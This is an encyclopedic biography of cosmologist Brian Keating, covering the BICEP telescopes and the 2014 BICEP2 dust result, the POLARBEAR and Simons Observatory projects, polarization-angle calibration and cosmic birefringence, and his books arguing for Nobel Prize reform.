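# Brian Keating: cosmologist, author and host of Into the Impossible

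## Education and the BICEP telescopes at the South Pole, 1993 to 2015

Brian Keating is an American experimental cosmologist and a professor of physics at the University of California, San Diego. He helps build telescopes that measure the polarization of the oldest light in the universe. He also writes books and hosts the podcast Into the Impossible. The best-known experiment he has worked on is BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole. In March 2014, its team announced a signal that looked like a trace of the universe's first instant. Within a year, the team took part in an analysis that attributed most of the signal to dust in the Milky Way.

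### The oldest light and its polarization

The universe began hot and opaque. About 380,000 years after the Big Bang, it had cooled enough for light to travel freely, and that light still arrives from every direction as faint microwaves. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered this cosmic microwave background (CMB) in 1965. Its temperature varies across the sky by only about one part in 100,000, and these variations trace slight differences in the density of the early universe.

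Polarized light oscillates more strongly in one direction than in others. The CMB became slightly polarized when it last scattered off free electrons, because the light an electron scattered was polarized if the electron received brighter light from two opposite sides than from the two sides at right angles to them. Astronomers can draw this polarization as a field of short dashes across the sky and split it mathematically into two kinds of pattern, called E modes and B modes. In E modes, the dashes around a warm or cool spot point inward or run in circles, and a mirror image looks the same. B modes have a curl, with the dashes slanting around a point like the blades of a pinwheel, and a mirror reverses the slant.

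Density differences in the early universe produced E modes but no B modes. Gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, would have produced both. Physicists expect such waves because of inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first fraction of a second. They developed the theory in the early 1980s to explain, among other things, why space is nearly flat and why widely separated parts of the sky look alike. Observations since then have agreed with its basic predictions, but Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, call it "a vast extrapolation from well-tested regimes in physics" because it concerns times shorter than 10⁻³² seconds.

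The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, is the strength of primordial gravitational waves relative to the density variations. The power in primordial B modes is directly proportional to r, so measuring those B modes gives r, which depends on the energy at which inflation took place. A positive value would be strong evidence for inflation. A null result would be weaker evidence against it, because the predicted values cover a very wide range, as Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*. An upper limit on r rules out particular models of inflation but not inflation in general.

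Two other sources of B modes complicate the search. Gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter it passes, turns some E modes into B modes, but mostly on scales well below a degree, whereas the primordial signal should peak at about 2°. Galactic dust is harder to separate from the primordial signal because it produces B modes on the same scales where that signal should appear. Dust grains line up with the Milky Way's magnetic field and emit polarized microwaves in both E and B modes.

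### Training, posts and early awards

Keating earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Case Western Reserve University in 1993, then a master's (1995) and a doctorate (2000) at Brown University under Peter Timbie. His curriculum vitae, last modified in May 2009, lists both Brown and the University of Wisconsin–Madison for the doctoral years, and his thesis experiment collected its data in Madison. He spent 2000 as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford. From 2001 to 2004 he held a National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowship at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), in the group of the cosmologist Andrew Lange. UCSD hired him as an assistant professor in 2004 and promoted him to associate professor in 2009 and professor in 2014. UCSD Profiles' *Brian Keating* dates his present title, Chancellor's Distinguished Professor of Physics, to 2019.

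Published accounts differ by a year on the dates of two of Keating's early awards. Keating lists his CAREER grant, the NSF's award for junior faculty, as running from 2006 to 2011, while some biographies give 2005. The NSF's entry for the grant is dated March 2006, which supports Keating. The grant's title begins "The Birth Pangs of the Big Bang" and names BICEP. Keating dates his Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers to 2007, while others give 2006. Both may be right, since the White House has often honored a year's recipients in the following year.

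### POLAR, the thesis experiment

When Keating was a graduate student, nobody had yet detected polarization in the CMB. His thesis instrument, POLAR (Polarization Observations of Large Angular Regions), was a microwave receiver with a cooled horn in place of a telescope mirror. Its beam was 7° wide, about fourteen times the width of the full Moon. It pointed straight up while the Earth's rotation carried a strip of sky overhead. The receiver compared two perpendicular polarizations in three bands between 26 and 36 gigahertz (GHz).

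The whole instrument also turned about its axis once every 30 seconds. A direction of polarization looks the same after half a turn, so a real signal rises and falls twice per rotation. Most equipment faults vary once per rotation or stay constant, so the team could filter them out.

POLAR gathered 746 hours of data between March 11 and May 29, 2000. The team kept 121 of them, having lost 35 percent of the total to weather alone. In *A Limit on the Large Angular Scale Polarization* (2001), Keating, O'Dell and colleagues reported no detection. At 95 percent confidence, they set upper limits of 10 microkelvin (millionths of a degree) on both E modes and B modes, or 8 microkelvin on E modes if B modes are absent. These were the tightest limits yet on such large scales. O'Dell's 2001 Wisconsin dissertation, *A New Upper Limit on the Large Angular Scale Polarization*, reported the same campaign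 and limits. Another instrument, DASI, made the first detection of CMB polarization in 2002. That detection formed the doctoral work of John Kovac, who later led BICEP2.

One argument for POLAR's design was used again for BICEP. According to POLAR's design paper, *An Instrument for Investigating the Large Angular Scale Polarization*, the signal should be weaker on large scales than on small ones, but the apparatus can be simpler and more compact. Leaving out the primary mirror also removes a source of false polarization.

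### BICEP and the case for a small telescope

At Caltech, Keating turned from E modes to the search for primordial B modes. *BICEP* (Keating, Ade and colleagues, 2003) describes a telescope for this search, named for Background Imaging of Cosmic Extragalactic Polarization. Keating and his colleagues presented it at a conference in Hawaii in 2002 and published the paper the following February.

A telescope's sharpness depends on the ratio of the wavelength to the width of its opening. At 150 GHz the wavelength is 2 millimeters, so a lens 20 centimeters across resolves details a little over half a degree wide, which is ample for a pattern that peaks near 2°. A large mirror would add fine detail, at scales where gravitational lensing dominates, but it would narrow the field of view. Keating, Ade and colleagues compared two mirror designs with a pair of lenses and found that the mirrors gave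 sharp images over only about 2° of sky, compared with 20° for the lenses. The lenses were also small enough to sit inside the cryostat at 4 degrees above absolute zero, which reduced the instrument's own glow.

The search did need sensitivity, because even if r were about 0.5, close to the upper limit at the time, the B modes would be about 300 billionths of a degree, at least 100 times fainter than the temperature differences in the CMB. This is why BICEP observed from the South Pole, where the air is clear and stable and the same patch of sky stays above the horizon all year.

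The design paper also warns that "little is known about the polarization characteristics of galactic foregrounds in the millimeter". BICEP was to observe at both 100 and 150 GHz. *Characterization of the BICEP Telescope for High-Precision Cosmic Microwave Background Polarimetry* (2009), which describes the telescope as built, explains that two bands help to distinguish the CMB from emission from the Milky Way.

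Judging by the technical papers, Keating played a leading part in a joint effort to develop the telescope. He is the first author and the contact for the 2003 paper, and his NSF fellowship helped to pay for the work. The paper has seven other authors, including Lange and James Bock of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and the telescope's detectors were a type that the Caltech and JPL group had developed for the Planck satellite. Keating and Lange also hold a joint patent on a device for modulating polarization. Short biographies tend to credit the telescope to Keating alone. According to the one on Edge, a website for essays and interviews by scientists, he received the presidential award "for a telescope he invented and deployed".

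The list grew as the telescope was developed. Keating (2004) named a team of fourteen in *BICEP*, a talk from January 2004. *The Robinson Gravitational Wave Background Telescope (BICEP)*, a 2006 description by Yoon, Ade and colleagues, has 27 authors, the first of whom is Ki Won Yoon, a graduate student at Caltech. The 2009 paper on the finished telescope cites both Yoon's paper and Keating's for the design. The BICEP2 team wrote in 2014 that its work "would not have been possible without the late Andrew Lange". These papers are consistent with the usual account that Keating conceived BICEP as a postdoctoral fellow, but they don't establish who first had the idea, and they make it hard to call him its sole inventor.

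BICEP, now known as BICEP1, observed from early 2006 until December 2008. *CMB from the South Pole* (2007), a review, called it the first CMB polarimeter built specifically to look for inflation's B modes. BICEP1 found none. *Measurement of Cosmic Microwave Background Polarization Power Spectra* (2009), by Chiang and colleagues, used two years of data to put r below 0.72 at 95 percent confidence. The same method applied to B-mode data from the WMAP satellite gave a much weaker limit, r < 6. *Degree-Scale CMB Polarization Measurements from Three Years of BICEP1 Data* (2013), by Barkats and colleagues, added the third year of data and lowered the BICEP1 limit slightly, to r < 0.70.

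Cosmologists already had a tighter limit, r < 0.22, from maps of the CMB's temperature combined with other data. But that method had little room for improvement, because there is only one sky to observe, and chance variation in its largest patterns creates uncertainty that better instruments can't reduce. B modes offered a way around this problem.

### BICEP2 and the announcement of March 2014

BICEP2 used the same mount and observing plan as BICEP1 but had new detectors. Its aperture was 26 centimeters, and *BICEP2 II* (2014) reports that it had about 500 detectors, all at 150 GHz. The team could map the sky more than ten times as fast as before, and spent three seasons, from 2010 to 2012, observing a patch covering about 1 percent of the sky. The resulting maps were deeper than BICEP1's but lacked a second frequency.

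Kovac, by then at Harvard, was the principal investigator and had led the team that proposed the telescope. Keating was one of 47 authors on the results paper, which lists Kovac and Clem Pryke of the University of Minnesota as contacts. The NSF grants for BICEP2 went to groups at Caltech, Harvard, Chicago and Minnesota. Keating had helped start the series and belonged to the collaboration, but he did not run BICEP2. He tells the experiment's story in his memoir *Losing the Nobel Prize*.

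The team announced its result on March 17, 2014, and the paper appeared in a journal that June. Ade, Aikin and colleagues compared the B modes in their map with the amount that lensing alone should produce, and found an excess of over 5σ on scales of a degree and more. (The σ, or standard deviation, measures how far a result lies from what chance would give, and physicists customarily require 5σ before claiming a discovery.) To check for faults in the instrument, they divided the data in many ways and subtracted one part from another, which cancels a real signal on the sky and tends to expose a false one. The excess passed these tests. Fitting it with primordial gravitational waves gave r = 0.20, with an uncertainty of +0.07 and −0.05, and disfavored r = 0 at 7.0σ.

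The team did not subtract any contribution from dust in that fit. No public map of polarized dust covered the field, which they had chosen because its dust looked exceptionally faint in maps of total brightness. To estimate the polarization from brightness, they had to assume what fraction of the dust's emission was polarized, typically about 5 percent. Their models predicted only a fifth to a tenth of the power needed to explain the excess.

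The 5 percent figure mattered a great deal because B-mode power rises with the square of the polarized fraction. For a model based on Planck's brightness map, the paper gives an approximate rule for the r that remains after dust is subtracted: r ≈ 0.20 − 13p², where p is the polarized fraction. This leaves an r of about 0.17 if p is 0.05, but nothing if p is 0.13. The team considered 13 percent well above the usual assumptions but acknowledged that the available data could not exclude it.

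The team's other evidence against dust came from BICEP1's 100 GHz map. Dust fades toward lower frequencies faster than the CMB does, so a signal from dust should barely have appeared in that map. The comparison favored the CMB, but at only 1.7σ. When the team simulated skies whose excess was pure dust, 45 of 500 looked even less like dust than the real data did. The result also conflicted with Planck's temperature data, which, combined with data from other experiments, had implied r < 0.11. By June the team had added a note on newly published Planck papers, which suggested that dust in their field "may well be higher" than in any of their models.

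### Why one frequency was not enough

At a single frequency, polarization from dust can look the same as polarization from gravitational waves. Their power varies somewhat differently with angular scale, since the primordial signal has a peak near 2° while dust power slopes gently. The BICEP2 team used this difference, but the shape of a faint signal is hard to measure in one small field, and nobody knew how far the dust in such a field might differ from the average.

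A second frequency changes the problem. Let C be the B-mode power from the CMB at 150 GHz and D the power from dust. BICEP2 measured their sum:

150 GHz map with itself: C + D

In the temperature units that cosmologists use, the CMB is equally bright at every frequency. Dust is about 25 times brighter at 353 GHz, the highest frequency at which Planck measured polarization. Correlating the two maps, which means multiplying them together and averaging, therefore gives a different sum:

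150 GHz map with 353 GHz map: C + 25D

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 24D, which gives D and then C. With only the first line, any split between C and D fits equally well, from an r of 0.2 with no dust to an r of 0 with plenty of it. More observing time at 150 GHz would have reduced the uncertainty in the sum but not in the split.

### Planck's dust maps and the joint analysis

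In September 2014, Planck researchers published the missing measurement in *Planck intermediate results. XXX. The angular power spectrum of polarized dust emission* (Adam, Ade and colleagues, 2014). They measured polarized dust at 353 GHz and scaled it down to 150 GHz. The average contamination across the BICEP2 field was equivalent to r = 0.207, enough to account for the whole excess. They found no part of the sky clean enough to search for primordial B modes without subtracting dust. The BICEP2 field was about twice as contaminated as some other patches, and they stressed that maps of total brightness, which the BICEP2 team had used to pick its field, cannot reliably identify the cleanest areas.

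This did not yet prove that dust had made the signal. Planck's map was noisy in so small a region, the area the Planck team analyzed was larger than BICEP2's, and extrapolating from 353 to 150 GHz added uncertainty. The two collaborations therefore pooled their data. They also included data from the Keck Array, a set of BICEP2-like receivers at the South Pole. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (Ade, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) had reported the array's measurements of B modes in the same field. The Keck data confirmed the excess at 150 GHz, so the BICEP2 team had measured a real signal from the sky.

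Keating also co-authored the joint paper of early 2015, which correlated the South Pole maps with Planck's. Ade, Aghanim and colleagues found that the pattern at 150 GHz matched the one at 353 GHz, where it was far brighter, as expected for dust. They detected dust at 5.1σ. For gravitational waves, their best-fit value was r = 0.048, with an upper limit of r < 0.12 at 95 percent confidence. If r were 0, noise would still produce at least as strong a preference for a positive value about 8 percent of the time, so the data gave no good reason to claim a detection. Dust accounts for most of the fall in r from 0.20, though the Keck maps also showed a somewhat weaker excess than BICEP2's, a difference that noise can explain.

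The new limit relied on an assumption about how steeply dust brightens with frequency. The South Pole and Planck data could not fix that slope by themselves, so the researchers took it from other parts of the sky. A shallower slope would have lowered the best value of r to 0.021, and a steeper one would have raised it to 0.073, both well below 0.20. The same fit detected B modes from gravitational lensing at 7.0σ, the strongest direct measurement of that effect at the time.

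By then the South Pole team had begun to restore the 100 GHz coverage that BICEP2 had dropped, and planned to use the Keck Array for this in the 2014 season.

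## Telescopes in Chile: POLARBEAR, the Simons Array and the Simons Observatory

While BICEP2 was observing from the South Pole, Keating was also helping to lead POLARBEAR (Polarization of Background Radiation), an experiment in Chile's Atacama Desert. It used a large mirror instead of the small lenses in the BICEP telescopes. POLARBEAR grew into the Simons Array and then became part of the Simons Observatory, whose first four telescopes were all operating by October 2026. The observatory's team hopes to detect primordial gravitational waves even if r is only a seventh of today's upper limit. For a signal that faint, an error of a fraction of a degree in the detectors' orientation matters, and Keating has worked on that problem since about 2012.

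### POLARBEAR and the Simons Array

Keating led POLARBEAR with Adrian Lee of the University of California, Berkeley. According to UC San Diego Today's *New Telescopes to Give UC San Diego Researchers Glimpse of the Beginning*, the NSF, the James B. Ax Family Foundation and an anonymous donor provided the first funding for POLARBEAR's telescope. The telescope had a 3.5-meter mirror and observed at 150 GHz. It could resolve details about 3.5 arcminutes across (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), roughly nine times finer than those BICEP2 could resolve.

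The mirror let the team observe the fine-scale B modes from gravitational lensing. These B modes depend on all the matter that the light has passed, including dark matter, so they show how cosmic structure grew. They also help cosmologists estimate the mass of neutrinos, low-mass particles that slow this growth.

In March 2014, a week before the BICEP2 announcement, the POLARBEAR team reported its first measurement of B-mode power, from 25 square degrees of sky. On scales from about a third to a tenth of a degree, the team ruled out an absence of lensing B modes at 97.2 percent confidence, or about 2σ. The signal was 1.12 times as strong as the standard cosmological model predicts, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.61. In 2017 the team added a second season of data, which halved the uncertainties, and ruled out an absence of B modes at 3.1σ. The measured strength fell to 0.60 times the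 prediction, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.25, which is low but compatible with the standard model. Neither result reached the customary 5σ threshold, which the joint analysis of BICEP2, Keck and Planck data had passed in the meantime on larger scales.

Like BICEP2, POLARBEAR observed at only one frequency, which was a weakness. Keating and Lee founded the Simons Array in 2012, with help from the Simons Foundation, to correct this. It was to have three POLARBEAR-type telescopes with new receivers covering four bands between 95 and 270 GHz. Each receiver would have more than 7,000 detectors, compared with about 1,300 on POLARBEAR.

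### How the Simons Observatory began

The Simons Array had a rival nearby, the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT), which had a 6-meter mirror and was led by Princeton University and the University of Pennsylvania. Keating describes how the two groups came together in *A Cosmic Merger Over Vegan Sprouts* (2020), an essay he wrote for the Simons Foundation's anniversary book. Jim Simons, the mathematician and hedge fund manager who had started the foundation with his wife Marilyn, called Keating shortly before Christmas 2014 and proposed a merger. Keating consulted Lee and two leaders of ACT, Mark Devlin of Pennsylvania and Suzanne Staggs of Princeton. At a lunch in Princeton in June 2015, he sketched the combined project for Simons on napkins: tens of thousands of detectors, with low frequencies to measure the Milky Way's radio emission and high frequencies to measure its dust. He estimated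 the cost at about $50 million.

The Simons Foundation agreed to fund the project in 2016 with a grant of $38.4 million. Heising-Simons Foundation's *The Simons Observatory* (2016) gives the grant's purpose as establishing the Simons Observatory, and lists another $1.7 million from the Heising-Simons Foundation itself. Together these make up the "$40 million" in the Simons Foundation's *Simons Observatory To Search for Origin of the Cosmos* (2016). The Simons Foundation began supporting the Simons Array in 2012, according to Luciani's *New $40 Million Observatory to Probe First Moments of Universe* (2016). Its $20 million grant in 2019 was for running the observatory over five years from 2022, and by then it had already committed $60 million, according to ASDNews' *Simons Foundation Contributes $20M More to Observatory Exploring Early Universe* (2019). Contrary to the funders' records, some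 biographies of Keating say that the 2016 grant was for the Simons Array and that the 2019 grant created the observatory.

The 2016 money went to UCSD, Pennsylvania, Princeton, Berkeley and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which also contributed their own funds. The University of Chicago later appeared among the founding institutions. In 2023 the NSF awarded $52.66 million for an upgrade, according to Columbia News' *Columbia Among Winners of Major Grant to Upgrade Prominent Observatory* (2023), and UCSD announced $30 million in funding, including a Simons Foundation grant to complete construction.

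The cost far exceeded Keating's estimate. In *西蒙斯天文台捕捉古老“余晖”，观测早期宇宙*, a summary of a report in *Science*, 王 (2026) puts it at $120 million, mostly from the Simons Foundation. In the undated slides *Simons Observatory*, Dunkley, Devlin and Staggs put the cost of the whole program at $200 million, including contributions from the NSF, Britain and Japan.

### Keating's role

Sources call Keating the observatory's director, project director or principal investigator, partly because the titles have changed. In 2016 he was project director and Devlin was spokesperson. In the 2020 essay he described himself as the director, responsible for the "overall project health", and wrote that Devlin, Lee and Staggs led the collaboration from day to day. By June 2024, *Simons Observatory Begins Hunt for Echoes of the Big Bang* (Sumner, 2024) listed him as principal investigator and Devlin and Staggs as co-directors.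 Keating's UCSD page also calls him principal investigator.

The slides by Dunkley and colleagues list Devlin and Staggs as directors and Jo Dunkley of Princeton as spokesperson, and do not mention Keating. An undated page on the Simons Foundation's website, *Simons Observatory*, still lists him as director. The observatory's own site attaches the initials "B.K." to the foundation's award. The most likely reading is that Keating was the first director and remains principal investigator, the person named on the founding grant, while Devlin and Staggs now direct the observatory.

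### Small and large telescopes on one site

The observatory stands 5,200 meters above sea level on Cerro Toco and combines the two designs Keating had worked on separately. Three small telescopes with lenses look for primordial B modes on scales of a degree or more, as BICEP did. A 6-meter telescope maps finer detail, which can help the team estimate the B modes that gravitational lensing adds and subtract them from the small telescopes' data.

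*The Simons Observatory* (Harrington, Gerras and colleagues, 2026) describes three small telescopes, each with an opening 42 centimeters wide, a field of view of 35° and more than 12,000 detectors. Two of them observe at 90 and 150 GHz, where the CMB is easiest to measure, and the third observes at 220 and 280 GHz, where dust is brighter. A disk called a half-wave plate spins continuously in front of the detectors and rotates the polarization of the light passing through it. A polarized signal from the sky therefore rises and falls four times per turn, which separates it from slow drifts in the atmosphere and electronics. In Keating's thesis experiment, the whole instrument had to turn for the same reason.

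Construction took longer than planned. In 2020 Keating expected all four telescopes to be in place by 2022, but the first two small ones did not begin test observations until late 2023. The large telescope followed in early 2025 and the third small one late that year. The large telescope began its main survey in October 2026, and later that month the Simons Foundation announced that the whole observatory was online.

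Harrington and colleagues, including Keating, measured the noise of the first two small telescopes. They expressed it as the smallest temperature difference the telescopes could detect in one second of observing, so a lower number is better.

| Frequency | Required | More ambitious goal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 GHz | 3.4 μK | 2.4 μK | 2.4 ± 0.3 μK |
| 150 GHz | 4.3 μK | 2.7 μK | 3.2 ± 0.4 μK |

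Noise falls with the square root of observing time, so at these values the pair can reach a given depth in about half the required time. One telescope is noticeably better than the other, with noise of 2.8 μK at 90 GHz against 4.5 μK. These measurements show how the instruments perform over short periods. The team has not yet published the analysis that will test whether maps from months of data are equally good.

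Early maps are already competitive with those from the Planck satellite, according to UT Austin's *Now Fully Online, Simons Observatory Begins Probe of Universe's Birth*, a version of the foundation's announcement from November 2026. The large telescope has also produced the most comprehensive images yet of the Milky Way in polarized microwaves and recorded flares from a star and activity around a supermassive black hole. The search for inflation will take longer, and Dunkley told *Science* that the team might be able to see primordial B modes in about five years.

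### The current limit on r

The tightest limit on r from B modes still comes from the South Pole program that Keating helped to start. In 2021 the BICEP/Keck collaboration used data taken through 2018 to put r below 0.036 at 95 percent confidence, less than a third of the 2015 limit. Harrington and colleagues still cited this as the best B-mode limit in September 2026. *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) mentions a later analysis by other researchers that lowered the limit to 0.032.

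The uncertainty on r in the BICEP/Keck result was 0.009. The Simons Observatory aims for about 0.001, and its leaders want it to detect r reliably if r is 0.005 or more. If r is smaller than that, the observatory would set a much tighter upper limit and exclude more models of inflation.

The observatory has also become more important to the field than its founders intended. In 2016 Devlin described it as a pathfinder for a much larger project, CMB-S4, which has since lost the support of the NSF and the Department of Energy. Dunkley acknowledges that the Simons Observatory will not match CMB-S4's planned sensitivity but says it covers the same scientific goals.

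### How a misaligned detector creates B modes

To map polarization, astronomers need to know which way each detector is oriented on the sky. If every detector is turned by a small angle α from its assumed direction, every dash on the polarization map also turns by α, just as it would if something had rotated the light itself. This changes the pattern the dashes form. A turn of 45° would convert E modes entirely into B modes, and a small one converts a little of them.

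Keating, Shimon and Yadav (2012), in *Self-Calibration of CMB Polarization Experiments*, give the formulas. If EE and BB are the true powers in E modes and B modes, and the two are uncorrelated, the telescope measures:

B-mode power = BB cos²(2α) + EE sin²(2α)

E-B correlation = ½ sin(4α) × (BB − EE)

For a misalignment of α = 0.37°, the sine of 0.74° is 0.0129 and its square is 0.00017, so about 0.017 percent of the E-mode power leaks into B modes. Half the sine of 1.48° is also 0.0129. Since BB is tiny compared with EE, the false correlation between E and B is about 1.3 percent of the E-mode power, with a minus sign. For small angles, the leaked power grows with the square of α while the correlation grows in proportion to α, so the correlation is a much more sensitive sign of a misalignment.

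Even a leak of 0.017 percent matters because primordial B modes are very faint. Abitbol (2015), in *Foreground-Induced Biases in CMB Polarimeter Self-Calibration*, estimated that an error of 0.5° produces a false signal equivalent to an r of about 0.002. The false signal scales with the square of the angle, so an error of 0.37° would be equivalent to an r of about 0.001, as large as the total uncertainty the Simons Observatory aims for.

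### Self-calibration and its cost

In 2012, Keating and his co-authors judged that existing methods could calibrate a telescope's polarization angle to within about 1° at best. Artificial sources often sat too close to the telescope to mimic light from the sky, and astronomical sources, such as the Crab Nebula, varied with time and frequency. Both kinds could be so bright that the detectors responded to them differently than to the CMB. To measure r = 0.01, the team wanted an error below 4 arcminutes (about 0.07°).

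They proposed using the CMB itself, which takes no extra observing time. Because a mirror reverses only the B modes, these should show no correlation on average with E modes or temperature if the laws governing the early universe and the light's journey are the same for mirror images. An experimenter can measure the two correlations, find the angle that would explain them and rotate the map back by that angle. If both correlations give the same angle, a misalignment is a plausible cause. Keating and his co-authors calculated that the E-B correlation could reveal an error of 0.05° for a hypothetical telescope covering 1 percent of the sky with a resolution of 4 arcminutes.

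The POLARBEAR team used it in *A Measurement of the Degree Scale CMB B-mode Angular Power Spectrum* (2019). They applied a correction of −0.61° ± 0.22°, after which the correlation between E and B was consistent with zero.

But self-calibration also removes any real rotation that is the same across the whole sky, so a team cannot then use the same data to look for one. Some theories predict such a rotation, called cosmic birefringence, in which new fields that violate mirror symmetry turn the polarization of light as it travels. Keating and his co-authors acknowledged that this effect and a miscalibrated telescope are "fully degenerate", meaning that measurements of the CMB alone cannot distinguish them. They argued that this does not matter in a search for primordial B modes, because the map needs the same correction whatever caused the rotation. A rotation that varies across the sky would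 still be detectable after self-calibration.

Galactic dust can also make self-calibration less accurate, because its E and B modes may be correlated. Abitbol found that this could cause an error of up to 0.5° for a low-resolution telescope observing a dusty region, but the error is negligible for telescopes that can use finer scales, where the CMB dominates.

Keating next looked for a better external reference. With Jonathan Kaufman and Bradley Johnson, he proposed CalSat, a small satellite carrying a polarized source of known orientation. It was meant to calibrate ground-based telescopes to about 0.05°, so they could measure a real rotation instead of erasing it. For this work, the three shared in the 2014 Buchalter Cosmology Prize, an award for new ideas in cosmology.

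### Cosmic birefringence and the 2026 test

Yuto Minami and Eiichiro Komatsu found a way to look for birefringence without an external source. Light from dust in the Milky Way travels too short a distance for a cosmic rotation to affect it noticeably, so only the detector error, α, rotates its polarization in a telescope's maps. Both α and the cosmic rotation, β, rotate the CMB's polarization, so comparing the two signals gives both angles. Komatsu and his colleagues applied the method to data from the Planck and WMAP satellites and obtained β = 0.34° ± 0.09°, according to the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' *The plot thickens*. Other recent analyses give values between 0.3° and 0.4°, with a statistical significance of 2.4σ to 4.8σ. A confirmed rotation would be evidence of physics beyond the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. But the method relies on an assumption about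 how strongly the dust's own E and B modes are correlated, and a wrong assumption would shift the result.

In September 2026, Lonappan, Keating and Arnold (2026), in *Differential Polarization Calibration*, tested part of this analysis in a way that avoids the dust assumption. Anto Lonappan is a postdoctoral fellow at UCSD, and Kam Arnold is a physicist there. Suppose that two maps have detector errors α₁ and α₂. The CMB in them is turned by α₁ + β and α₂ + β. Subtracting one from the other cancels β:

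(α₁ + β) − (α₂ + β) = α₁ − α₂

To measure this difference, they correlated the B modes of each map with the E modes of the other, subtracted one result from the other, and compared the remainder with the power common to both maps. The method requires the dust's E and B modes to change with frequency in nearly the same way. The ratio of their powers varied by only 3.6 percent across three frequencies, which implied an error below 0.01°.

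The team used eight Planck maps, two at each of four frequencies from 100 to 353 GHz. The maps form 28 pairs, but only seven of the differences in angle between them are independent. These differences agreed with those from the Minami-Komatsu method. If both methods were measuring the same angles, chance would produce a disagreement at least this large 32 percent of the time. The test was fairly sensitive. At 95 percent confidence, it would have detected a discrepancy of 0.02° to 0.03° in a single map at 217 or 353 GHz, though at 100 GHz the discrepancy would have had to be 0.1° to 0.2°.

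This result supports the relative angles in the earlier analysis, but it cannot show that the sky has rotated, because the differences would not change if all eight sets of detectors were off by the same additional 0.37°. To get a value for β, Lonappan and colleagues had to take the overall angle from the Minami-Komatsu analysis, since no external calibration of Planck is accurate to 0.1°. They then measured the total rotation again using only the 100 and 143 GHz maps, and found β = 0.37° ± 0.12°. The Minami-Komatsu method had given 0.37° ± 0.11° from the same eight maps. Lonappan and colleagues call their value conditional because it relies on the angle from that analysis, and it should not count as a second detection at 3σ.

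An independent measurement needs a telescope whose overall angle is known. The Simons Observatory could provide one, because its team can calibrate a small telescope and transfer the result to the large one by comparing their maps. *The Simons Observatory* (2026), a November study of calibration methods, found that the angle is still the main instrumental limit on measuring birefringence with the large telescope. The transfer helps only if the combined error from the small telescope and the comparison is smaller than the large telescope's own error. The comparison is currently the weaker step, because the ranges of angular scales the two telescopes measure overlap too little.

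## Books about the Nobel Prize, 2018 to 2025

Keating has written three books about the Nobel Prize. In the first, *Losing the Nobel Prize* (2018), he argues that competition for the prize contributed to the BICEP2 error and that the prize needs reform. The other two, *Into the Impossible: Think Like a Nobel Prize Winner* (2021) and *Focus Like a Nobel Prize Winner* (2025), offer advice from laureates he has interviewed. He also co-narrated a 21-hour audiobook of Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, released in 2022.

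### BICEP2 in the memoir

W. W. Norton published *Losing the Nobel Prize* on April 24, 2018. It combines a history of cosmology with Keating's life story and an insider's account of BICEP2. Three "broken lens" chapters cover the prize's effects on credit, money and collaboration, according to Astronomy's *Losing the Nobel Prize* (2018).

Keating openly says he wanted to win a Nobel Prize, partly because of a rivalry with his father, the mathematician James Ax, who became a full professor at Cornell at about 27. Ax and Keating's mother divorced when Keating was about seven, and father and son then had no contact for about 15 years. They competed with each other after they reunited. In Quanta Magazine's *Brian Keating's Quest for the Origin of the Universe*, Keating says he knew he could not match Ax in mathematics, "but I thought I could win something that he never won". Detecting inflation's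 B modes looked like a way to do it.

By the day of the BICEP2 announcement, Keating no longer expected a share of the Nobel Prize. Other leaders of the experiment saw POLARBEAR as a competitor, and he felt that they had forced him out. *Losing the Nobel Prize*, on Jeff Foust's website The Space Review, quotes him comparing himself to a Facebook co-founder whose stake Mark Zuckerberg had diluted. Keating suspects that the limit of three laureates gave his colleagues a motive to exclude him. In *BICEP2's eyes on the prize*, the cosmologist Lloyd Knox (2018) wondered how those colleagues would tell the story.

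The BICEP2 team greatly feared that Planck would publish first. The Planck team would not share its dust map, which BICEP2 needed, so the BICEP2 researchers took an unofficial one from a slide in a Planck researcher's presentation. They also decided not to wait for peer review, because the likely referees were competitors who would learn of the result and might rush to publish their own. Keating writes that he raised concerns about dust but eventually gave in: "I saw what I wanted to see". He told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2018) that he had been comfortable holding a press conference first, but that in retrospect someone outside the team should have examined the results.

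### The case against the prize

In 2015 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences invited Keating to nominate candidates for the next year's physics prize. He compared the invitation with Alfred Nobel's will, which left money to reward work from "the preceding year", with one share for "the person" who had made the most important discovery or invention in physics. But the Academy let Keating name up to three people and choose much older work. His ideal is the first physics prize, which went to Wilhelm Röntgen for discovering X-rays. Röntgen had made the discovery alone in 1895, and doctors were using X-rays within weeks.

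The will is an awkward basis for Keating's argument, because a literal reading would allow only one winner, for the previous year's work. That would suit large collaborations even less than the present rules do. His request elsewhere that the committee treat the will as "a living document" fits his aims better. *The Absurdity of the Nobel Prizes in Science*, in *The Atlantic*, made a stronger version of the argument, that the committee can hardly cite the will as a reason to refuse other changes when it already departs from it.

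Keating mainly criticizes the limit of three laureates per prize. He thinks it gives the public a false picture of science as the work of lone geniuses, and gives members of a large team a reason to push one another aside. He also blames institutions. He told Physics Today that few scientists would say a Nobel is their sole aim, just as few actors would say that about an Oscar, but that funding agencies, like film studios, want prizes to show their patrons.

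His best example, described in *It's Time to Rethink the Nobel Prizes* (Scientific American, 2017), is LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves directly. LIGO's team announced the discovery on February 11, 2016, eleven days after nominations for that year closed. Many physicists expected the prize to go to the project's founders, Rainer Weiss, Kip Thorne and Ronald Drever, though some thought Barry Barish deserved a share. Drever died in March 2017, and the committee honored the other three that October. Keating objects that one arbitrary rule, the ban on posthumous awards, let the committee avoid a problem created by another, the limit of three winners per prize. He suggested a posthumous prize for Vera Rubin, whose measurements of galaxies provided crucial evidence for dark matter.

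He also criticizes the secrecy of nominations and the narrow range of winners. When the book came out, only two women had won the physics prize, Marie Curie and Maria Goeppert Mayer. Donna Strickland, Andrea Ghez and Anne L'Huillier had also won it by 2025.

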